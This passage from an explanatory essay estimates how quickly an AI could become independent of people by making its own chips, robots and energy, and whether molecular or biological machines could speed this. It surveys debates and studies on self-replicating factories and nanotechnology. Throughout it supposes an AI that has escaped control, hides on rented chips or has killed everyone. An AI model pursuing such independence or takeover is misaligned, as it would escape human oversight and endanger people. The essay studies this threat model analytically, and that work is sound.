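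The AI would therefore have years, perhaps ten or more, to learn how to make chips, as long as it did not need many more of them. If it ran 14,000 chips and 9% failed each year, it would need only about 1,260 replacements a year. At that scale, it could take them from the hardware people left behind, though it would not yet be self-sufficient. Its robots, batteries and power electronics would also wear out, some of them probably long before the chips, so it would almost immediately need machines that could do repairs.

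## How fast could it build its own robots and chips?

An AI running on leftover chips would have to start making new ones before they ran out, and it would need robots to do the work. How long this took would depend on how complete an industry it had to build and how quickly that industry could copy itself. NASA studied both questions in 1980 for a factory on the Moon.

### A factory that copies itself

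A NASA working group calculated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, but less than 20 years if the machinery could also build more of itself (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*).

A ten-week summer study then worked out what such a factory would contain. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" that would land on the Moon, dig up soil, extract metals from it, make parts and assemble them into machines. The seed would copy itself in a year, so if every copy did the same, 100 tons would become about 100,000 in ten years. However, the team chose one year as a trial value and checked it only against rough estimates of mass and power. The study is therefore better evidence about what a self-copying factory needs than about how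 fast it could grow.

The team divided closure, the factory's ability to supply itself, into three questions: could it make every kind of part, enough of each, and fast enough? Adding a machine to make a missing part may create new gaps, because the machine has parts of its own. Suppose making each part requires, on average, m parts that are not yet on the list. A list of n parts then grows to n / (1 − m). If m is 0.5, the list doubles, and if m is 0.99, it grows a hundredfold. If m is 1 or more, the list grows without limit. *Are self replicating machines feasible* recommends standard parts for this reason.

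The last few per cent of the factory's materials are the hardest to obtain. In three sets of estimates, the factory could obtain more than 90% of its materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. To obtain all of them, it would have to process 45 kilograms if it used only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 if it used the 84 that American industry used. The team suggested shipping the last 5–10% from Earth as "vitamins".

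Those figures cover chemical elements, which an AI on Earth could get more easily from ores and scrap. Chipmaking machinery is a bigger obstacle. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, argue that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure because chipmaking needs heavy, advanced equipment. Their plan for a lunar industry starts with 12 tons of machinery and takes about 20 years. The first machines build cruder ones, comparable to those of the 1700s, and later generations improve. Earth supplies the chips until the lunar industry can build its own chipmaking machines. But the plan assumes, rather than shows, that after a couple more decades of progress robots will build those machines as easily as people do.

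An AI on Earth could scavenge the chips it couldn't make itself. This would work well for a robot population of constant size, but badly for a growing one. If the need for chips doubled every year, a stock equal to 1,000 times the first year's use would last only about ten years.

### How people make a chip

Chipmakers begin with quartz. They heat it with carbon to get silicon, purify the silicon until roughly one atom in a billion is foreign, grow it into a single crystal and slice that into wafers 30 centimetres across. In the chip factory, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto it. Other machines etch material away or add more, following the pattern, and clean and measure the result. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times, in over a thousand steps that take about three months.

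Factories make the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Once the wafer is finished, other machines test the chips, cut them apart and mount each processor beside stacks of memory.

In chip factories, ceiling-mounted carriers already move the wafers between machines, so few people touch them. The factories still need people to service the machines, replace worn parts and work out why a batch has failed. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee said factories keep staff on at night because sometimes a machine breaks, and somebody has to know how to fix that particular machine. Many more people work for the companies that supply the gases, lenses, pumps and spare parts.

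### Could an AI learn the trade?

Much of this expertise is tacit, so Lee thinks restarting abandoned chip factories might take decades. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI to do the work, or that the AI could learn it by trial and error.

Cotra's answer about training depends on what companies have done before the AI needs the knowledge. Collier, who moderated the debate, doubted that companies would have the same incentive to automate the thousands of obscure components further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. This is plausible for similar jobs, but a pump manufacturer's methods may not be recorded anywhere an AI could learn from.

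Each wafer takes three months to make, which would limit how quickly an AI could learn chipmaking by trial and error. If it had to wait for finished chips before each correction, ten rounds would take two and a half years. It could shorten this by testing many variations at once and measuring wafers partway through. Better reasoning should also reduce the number of rounds needed, but the AI would still have to wait for each one.

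TSMC started building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, even though it had money, working designs and experienced staff to send from Taiwan. Some of that time went on building work and on finding and training local workers, which an AI with capable robots might avoid. But if TSMC took three or more years to copy a factory that already worked elsewhere, it is hard to believe that an AI starting without experienced staff would do it in weeks. Lee's estimate of decades could be too long for an AI that was much better than people at diagnosing faults.

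### A simpler way to print chips

Byrnes argues that companies have designed today's chip industry to be cheap rather than simple. He would replace EUV machines with electron-beam lithography, in which a narrow beam of electrons draws the pattern directly on the wafer. Electron-beam machines can draw finer details than EUV machines and are much easier to build, but they are extremely slow because the beam draws features one at a time. Byrnes accepts that an AI might need millions of them, in warehouses covering square kilometres.

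By a rough calculation, a single-beam machine would take about 41 days to draw one layer on a wafer. The time equals the charge the film needs per unit of area, multiplied by the area exposed and divided by the beam's current. This estimate assumes that the beam exposes half of a 700-square-centimetre wafer at 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, with a current of 10 nanoamps. An EUV machine can process around 200 wafers an hour, so matching one would take roughly 200,000 single-beam machines.

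But a small AI population could manage with far fewer machines. The 14,000 chips in the earlier solar-farm example would need about 1,260 replacements a year. If each wafer yielded 30 good processors and had 80 layers, that would mean 42 wafers and 3,360 layers, which fewer than 400 electron-beam machines could draw. The memory beside each processor takes several times as much silicon, so the total might be a couple of thousand machines. Today's whole stock of chips would need three or four million replacements a year, which would take about a million machines for the processors alone, so Byrnes's "millions" is about right for an AI population on that scale.

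These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since finer patterns often need a weaker beam and a more sensitive film needs less charge. Machines with many beams would be faster. The Dutch company Mapper developed one with tens of thousands of beams, but the company went bankrupt in 2018.

Byrnes's proposal would remove the most difficult machine in the factory. An AI would still have to purify silicon, deposit and etch dozens of layers, keep out dust and make the memory. It would also have to build the electron-beam machines, which themselves contain chips, vacuum pumps and precise electron lenses. The proposal makes it more plausible that an isolated AI could eventually make chips, but is little help in estimating how many years the AI would need to get every other step working.

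### The robots that exist now

Robots are further along than an independent chip industry. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that pace, they would make about 64,000 in 2026. The trend may not last, because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity and few can do much useful work. Companies also made 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robot arms and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners.

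Hands are the weakest part of today's humanoid robots. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025). Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that spending billions of dollars on training will not make these robots dexterous. In Collier's summary of his argument, robots lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so there is no suitable data to train them on. A video of someone picking up an egg does not show how hard they squeeze. Brooks still expects plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models.

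Collier also mentioned a common reply, that a robot hand might combine a pressure sensor with infrared, much as driverless cars use radar and laser sensors to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. If such sensors were good enough, robots could gather the missing data quickly. Ten thousand of them, practising around the clock for six weeks, would record ten million hours of touch.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, goes further and argues that hardware isn't what limits robots. His evidence comes from machines under human control. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and also perform surgery and build underwater structures by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, just two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Robots with simple grippers and ordinary cameras can already fold laundry and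 assemble cardboard boxes.

This is good evidence that better control would get much more out of existing bodies, as Cotra suspects. It is weaker evidence that touch is unnecessary, because someone using a hook can feel the pull of the cable and often has a natural hand as well. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost and practice, and production would probably bring the price down. If not, Brooks and Lee are right that something basic is missing.

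Binder's examples also don't show that a robot could work for years without expert maintenance. Lee points out that a cut finger heals, and that engineers can't build anything similar from steel and plastic.

Durability affects how fast a robot population can grow. Suppose each robot's work produces one new robot a year. If robots last ten years on average, the population doubles in about nine months. If they last two years, it takes nearly seventeen months. If they last only one year, the population never grows, because every new robot replaces a broken one.

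Sources also disagree about how far robot prices can fall. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's argument that robots can't become cheaper the way chips did, because a machine that lifts real loads can't keep shrinking. Brooks thinks smaller machines might cut prices by a factor of four. But Denain and Rivière report that Chinese companies sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics. Binder puts the price of a child-sized humanoid from China's Unitree at about $13,500. Mass production and competition can evidently lower prices a lot even if robots can't shrink.

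### How fast human factories could make them

Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand for them. They assume that ordinary human engineers and workers run the factories and that robots do not yet help build more robots.

Building factories would cause the first delay. Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but similar projects outside China usually take at least two years. Converting an existing American car factory can take six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas factories.

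Precision gears would be the next bottleneck. Every major joint needs a reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Current production of suitable reducers could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to them. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, though, and need no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think that high demand could raise output 10 to 30 times.

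Denain and Rivière conclude that by the end of 2030, companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. In AI 2027, factories are making a million robots a month within about a year of the first superintelligence. That rate, 12 million a year, is slightly above Denain and Rivière's plausible range, and reaching it takes about a third as long. A superintelligence might manage the work better and start converting factories earlier, so their estimate does not rule out the scenario, but they found nothing comparable in history. During the Second World War, the growth of American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber production grew faster, but the industry took four years to build from almost nothing.

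### The industrial explosion

Once robots build robots, growth no longer depends on the number of human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, describes this happening in three stages.

At first, AI directs each human worker as an expert supervisor would. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They base this estimate partly on how much more the best workers produce than average ones. The researcher David Manheim objected that they had assumed a normal distribution of ability. If a few workers are instead many times better than everyone else, AI could raise output further. But the gain would probably be smaller wherever machines already limit production, since better supervision can't make a furnace melt steel ten times faster.

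Robots then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots and their factories could double about once a year, assuming that AI does all the thinking and machines remain much as they are today. Later, much smaller machines might double in days or weeks, an estimate based on how quickly living things reproduce. One reader asked why they treated biology as a limit, since evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. Machines might eventually double faster than that, but somebody would first have to build them.

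In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical series, Binder tests the one-year estimate with US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He combines the tables with data on how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly that equipment wears out, then finds the mix of industries that would grow fastest if the economy reinvested everything it made.

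Suppose an industry makes only its own machines. It needs *K* dollars of equipment to produce one dollar of output a year, and it spends *a* dollars of that output on materials and *d* on replacing worn equipment. If the rest becomes new equipment, the industry grows at a rate of (1 − *a* − *d*) / *K*. If *K* is 1, *a* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.1, it grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months.

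With robots at $30,000 each and factories running as they do now, Binder's full calculation gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. If robots and their computing power cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises to 2.1 years. Running every factory around the clock, apart from necessary maintenance, lowers it to about ten and a half months. Adding construction delays and more expensive mining and energy brings it back to 1.2 years. People consuming some of the output would slow growth further, unless the AI had got rid of them.

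The tables are good evidence that today's industry produces enough machinery to copy itself in a year or two, but they cannot show that robots could do every job. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

Binder's answer to this problem works only while people are available. If machines could do 19 tasks out of 20, he argues, all the human workers could move to the remaining one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. This is a strong argument if people cooperate with AI. But if the AI had killed everyone, or if people refused to work, nobody would do the twentieth task, and chip production would stop if it depended on that task.

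The transition would also take longer than the doubling time suggests, because today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services and has few of the machine tools needed to build robots. Binder expects total output to take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production could grow faster because it would start from almost nothing, reaching tens of millions within a few years.

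### How many doublings?

Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million means multiplying by 10,000. Since 2<sup>13.3</sup> is about 10,000, this takes 13.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time from 10,000 to 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Illustration of much better technology | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | Recent growth in humanoid production | 6.7 years |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar's robot factories | 13.3 years |
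| 1.2 years | Binder, with construction delays and resource costs | 16 years |
| 2.2 years | Binder, with part of the output consumed | 29 years |

The six-month figure is for annual sales of robots made in factories that people run, not for robots copying themselves. The doubling time would probably shorten as the technology improved. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the whole process would take about seven and a half years.

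The number of robots the AI starts with matters just as much. If human factories had already supplied ten million, reaching 100 million would take only 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years at one doubling a year. An AI that let people build those ten million would need ten fewer years of growth than one that started alone with 10,000. An AI that only wanted to maintain a small number of chips would be unlikely to need 100 million robots, although even a small chip industry needs many kinds of machines.

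### What intelligence can speed up

Better planning can remove much of the time factories now waste. Binder's doubling time falls from 1.2 years to just over six months if every machine runs every hour of the week, not counting construction delays and resource costs. That is a theoretical limit, since machines have to cool and cutting tools wear out. A superintelligent AI could also produce fewer failed designs, simplify products so they need fewer kinds of parts, and shorten construction by having everything arrive when the builders need it.

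Other delays come from physics and chemistry. Separating a metal from its ore takes energy, and a solar panel can't supply any until it's built. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that a solar power system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Today's silicon panels take about a year. His design uses very thin panels built to last only one year, and some technology that nobody yet produces at scale.

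The factories that make the panels need energy too. Including these factories and the time needed to build them, Binder puts the doubling time for the energy system at about 10 to 23 days. Refining copper with electricity takes about a week and is hard to speed up. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and moving materials between sites adds further delay. These figures suggest that energy would eventually allow doubling in weeks, but they assume plenty of robot labour and decades of engineering progress, which an AI would have to make first.

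Binder thinks robots and chips might be harder to speed up than energy, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. But wafers spend a good part of their three months in the factory waiting for the next machine, because factories keep expensive equipment busy by letting work queue up. An AI that cared more about speed than cost could build extra machines to shorten the queues. Each wafer would still have to go through over a thousand steps in order, and a fault in an early layer might not show up until the finished chip was tested.

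## Could molecular or biological machines replace factories?

Robot factories might double about once a year, so an AI that relied on them could become self-sufficient within months only if people had already built most of what it needed. Machines the size of bacteria might double in hours. If they could live on air, water and sunlight, and could build whatever an AI system runs on, the AI would not need mines, chip factories or humanoid robots. The prediction that a superintelligence would be independent within days or months therefore depends mostly on such machines, which nobody has built.

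### Drexler's proposal

The engineer Eric Drexler outlined the idea in *Molecular Engineering* (1981). Scientists would first learn to design proteins, the folded chain molecules that perform most functions in living cells. They would then use proteins to make machinery that could build devices to atomic specifications by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, Drexler named such a machine an *assembler* in 1986 and predicted that it could "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern".

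Chemists normally mix molecules and let them collide at random. An assembler would instead press a chosen molecule against a chosen spot, a method called *mechanosynthesis*. Freitas and Merkle compare the assembler to an industrial robot. A single assembler would be almost useless, because everyday objects contain so many atoms. Even if it placed a million pairs of carbon atoms a second, it would need about 800 million years to make one gram. So the first assembler would have to build more assemblers.

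Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) gives detailed designs for molecular machines, including a gear of about 3,500 atoms. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence with this technology could make tiny factories that copy themselves using sunlight and air and join up to build things as large as power plants. Trees already use sunlight to make wood, mostly out of carbon from the air.

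Some forms of molecular manufacturing would still leave an AI dependent on existing infrastructure. Drexler came to prefer desktop "nanofactories" to microscopic machines that copy themselves. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists the requirements as a simple fuel such as natural gas or propane, electricity, and a way to keep cool. An AI with a desktop nanofactory would still need somebody to run the pipeline and the power station, unless the nanofactory could make replacements for those too.

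Machines operating outdoors would also be limited by materials and sunlight. *grey goo is unlikely*, an essay on why such machines may not outdo living cells, notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. Small machines would also need as much sunlight as any other solar collector. If they turned 10% of it into electricity, they would need to cover about a square kilometre of sunny ground to run the 14,000 chips in the earlier solar-farm example. Once they had covered the available ground, extra copies would add no power.

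### What living things prove

Nature has already produced programmable factories that copy themselves and very efficient hardware for thinking. Some bacteria can double in about twenty minutes, and each one contains thousands of ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and build whatever protein they specify. Some proteins make other materials, such as wood and bone. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas the thirteen chips that hold a trillion-parameter model need about 20 kilowatts with cooling.

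Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers could do much better than nature, and they expect a superintelligence to build machines that are to cells what aeroplanes are to birds. Evolution can't plan ahead, and every intermediate step has to be useful. Even a mutation that raises reproduction by 3% takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Proteins hold their shape mostly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond.

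Aeroplanes carry far more than birds and fly much faster, but they can't copy themselves, so people have to build every one in a factory. Self-copying is the ability an independent AI would need most, and no machine people have designed comes close to a bacterium at it. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee also used birds as an example, saying that nobody is close to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

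The example of life also doesn't show how long such machines would take to design, or that they could run an AI. Bacteria can't make computer chips, and nobody knows how to load a model's weights into living neurons. In 2022 Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 neurons in a dish had learned to play a crude version of Pong. An AI running on scavenged chips might get fuel or plastics from engineered microbes, but it would not pass Cotra's test for self-sufficiency until it had a way to make new chips or a substitute for them.

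Even simplifying an existing cell has taken a lot of trial and error. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute tried to strip a bacterium down to the genes it needed to live and multiply. Their first complete design, based on what biologists already knew, did not produce a living cell. In 2016, after three rounds of designing, building and testing, they had a working cell with 473 genes, but they did not know what 149 of them did. A superintelligence might have needed fewer rounds, but it would have had the same gaps in the data.

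### Moving atoms in the laboratory

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers could not work because their "fingers" would be too fat to control all the atoms involved in a reaction and too sticky to release the atom they were holding. Drexler replied that his machines would have no fingers and would instead position molecules so that the desired reaction was the most likely one.

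In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a National Research Council committee reviewing US nanotechnology research found no basic physical barrier to patterning a surface atom by atom. But to make large objects, the proposed machines would have to work fast, with very few errors and almost perfect energy efficiency, and nobody could yet build the tools needed to make the first ones. The committee concluded that what such machines could eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted".

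The committee compared Drexler's work to a 1903 paper on space travel by the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, and to studies of elevators into space. Tsiolkovsky was right about rockets, but the first satellite did not reach orbit until 1957. Nobody has built a space elevator. The review therefore gives no reason to call molecular manufacturing impossible, but it shows that in 2006 experts had no plan for achieving it.

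According to *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, the Nanofactory Collaboration hoped to have nanofactories on the market by 2030, but almost all its members were theorists. In one of their simulations, a germanium-tipped tool failed to deposit a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface four times out of five, though in a later simulation it succeeded every time. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurry images. It then switched to silicon, which is easier to work with.

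titotal guessed that, at the 2023 rate of research, nanofactories were at least sixty years away, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts' own forecasts had been inaccurate. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010. Lee wrote in Understanding AI in 2023 that he knew of no meaningful progress since the National Academies review.

Since then, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, working with Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle of the original collaboration, have made progress by inverting the usual microscope arrangement. Normally a sharp metal needle moves over a surface, but they move a flat piece of silicon over upright molecules. Each molecule can produce an image of the silicon above it and then add or remove atoms there.

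In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They arranged nine pairs in the shape of an X and joined pairs into four-atom chains. Smalley's objections did not hold for these reactions. Researchers can now place carbon atoms on silicon, though titotal's earlier claim that they could not place even a few on diamond may still be true.

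This is still a very long way from a self-copying machine. The team worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero, in a vacuum, and used a fresh molecule for each pair it placed. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, from a cryonics newsletter written in the hope that nanotechnology will one day repair frozen patients, acknowledges that the experiments "do not constitute a molecular assembler".

Errors are also much too common for anything complicated. If each step fails with probability e, a product that needs n steps will be perfect with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. Cowie and colleagues' most complex pattern took four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so all four would succeed about 70% of the time. Building Drexler's 3,500-atom gear from pairs of atoms would take 1,750 steps, and an even chance of a perfect gear without repairs would require each step to fail no more than about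 once in 2,500 attempts. Repairs would help, and the Ottawa team has already removed a stray atom that an earlier step left behind.

### What calculation can replace

The Ottawa experiments also show why even a very good theorist would still need a laboratory. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues used a tool that holds a pair of carbon atoms on a germanium atom. When they pressed the carbon against bare silicon and pulled back, the carbon could stay behind or come away with a silicon atom attached. They calculated the strength of the bonds on either side of the carbon as 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts, a difference too small to predict the result. In the experiment, the carbon stayed behind in 107 of 197 attempts.

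They then replaced the germanium with carbon, which they had calculated would hold the pair more firmly, and also changed the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. So calculation led them to a design that worked the first time, but only after they had seen in experiments how the old one behaved.

Better calculations could answer more of these questions in advance. The equations of quantum mechanics describe such reactions very accurately, but the computation needed to solve them exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations, and titotal writes that good simulations can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer. A superintelligence might find much better approximations, but it would still have to know which atoms were on a real surface, including any contamination.

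Computation has replaced far more laboratory work with proteins than with mechanosynthesis. Finding one protein's structure by experiment used to take months or years, and AlphaFold 2 can often predict it in minutes. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over several decades. Mechanosynthesis has only the results of some hundreds of operations, so an AI would have to collect most of the data itself or manage without it.

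AI can also design new proteins. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported that about one in five proteins designed by its program RFdiffusion stuck to their intended targets, roughly a hundred times the success rate of older methods. BindCraft, a tool published in 2025, raised the average to nearly half. Researchers can now test dozens of designs instead of many thousands. They still have to make and measure each protein, which usually takes days or weeks, and sticking to a target is much simpler than self-replication.

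Automated laboratories can shorten the wait between tests. At the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots mix powders, heat them and examine the results with X-rays. In 2023 the lab reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists disputed whether any of the compounds were new, partly because they thought the software had misread the X-ray data. A more intelligent system should make fewer such mistakes, but it could not make the powders react much faster.

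### How many rounds of experiments?

An AI could run thousands of tests at once, so the total number of tests matters less than the number of successive rounds, where each round depends on the results of earlier ones. The table shows how long different numbers of rounds would take.

| Rounds in sequence | At one day each | At one week each | At one month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 10 weeks | 10 months |
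| 100 | 3 months | 2 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 19 years | 83 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need few rounds and to make each one shorter. For example, they suggest on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that it might order one bacterium able to make many drugs, rather than order each drug separately. This would save time if the bacterium worked, but otherwise the AI would have to find out which of many changes had gone wrong.

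Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, debated the question with titotal in the comments on titotal's review. Kokotajlo argued that the slow pace of human research is weak evidence about what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He put the chance that they would produce some kind of powerful nanofactory at about 50%, which he called a wild guess, but gave only 5% to one made of diamond-like material. titotal was over 95% confident that self-copying machines more impressive than bacteria are possible, but doubted that even a million cooperating superintelligences could invent them in a few years.

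According to titotal, the main obstacle is the laboratory. An AI that uses human technicians has to work at their pace, and to replace them it would first need people to build it a specialised automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that people following an AI's instructions could work faster than usual, and that the automated laboratory might take less than a year or two. His answer assumes "an obedient human nation of servants". An AI that governments trusted might have something close to that, but one hiding on a few thousand rented chips would not.

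Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, complain that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are. They propose choosing one technology, specifying how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and estimating how long the work would take. The only public example they know of is Binder's study of solar power. Nobody has published a similar estimate for molecular manufacturing.

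Denain and Ho quote Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology "a year or two" after it began inventing new technologies. In the debate with Lee, she made the weaker claim that this route can't be given a very low probability. She did not limit the route to Drexler's designs, since laboratory work might lead to something partly biological and larger than a nanomachine. Allowing for such machines makes success more likely, because an AI could start from cells that already copy themselves. But the more its machines resembled living cells, the harder it would be for them to make anything like a computer chip.

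At one round of experiments a week, Cotra's timeline of a year or two would allow 50 to 100 rounds, while the decades Lee thinks it might take would allow a thousand or more.
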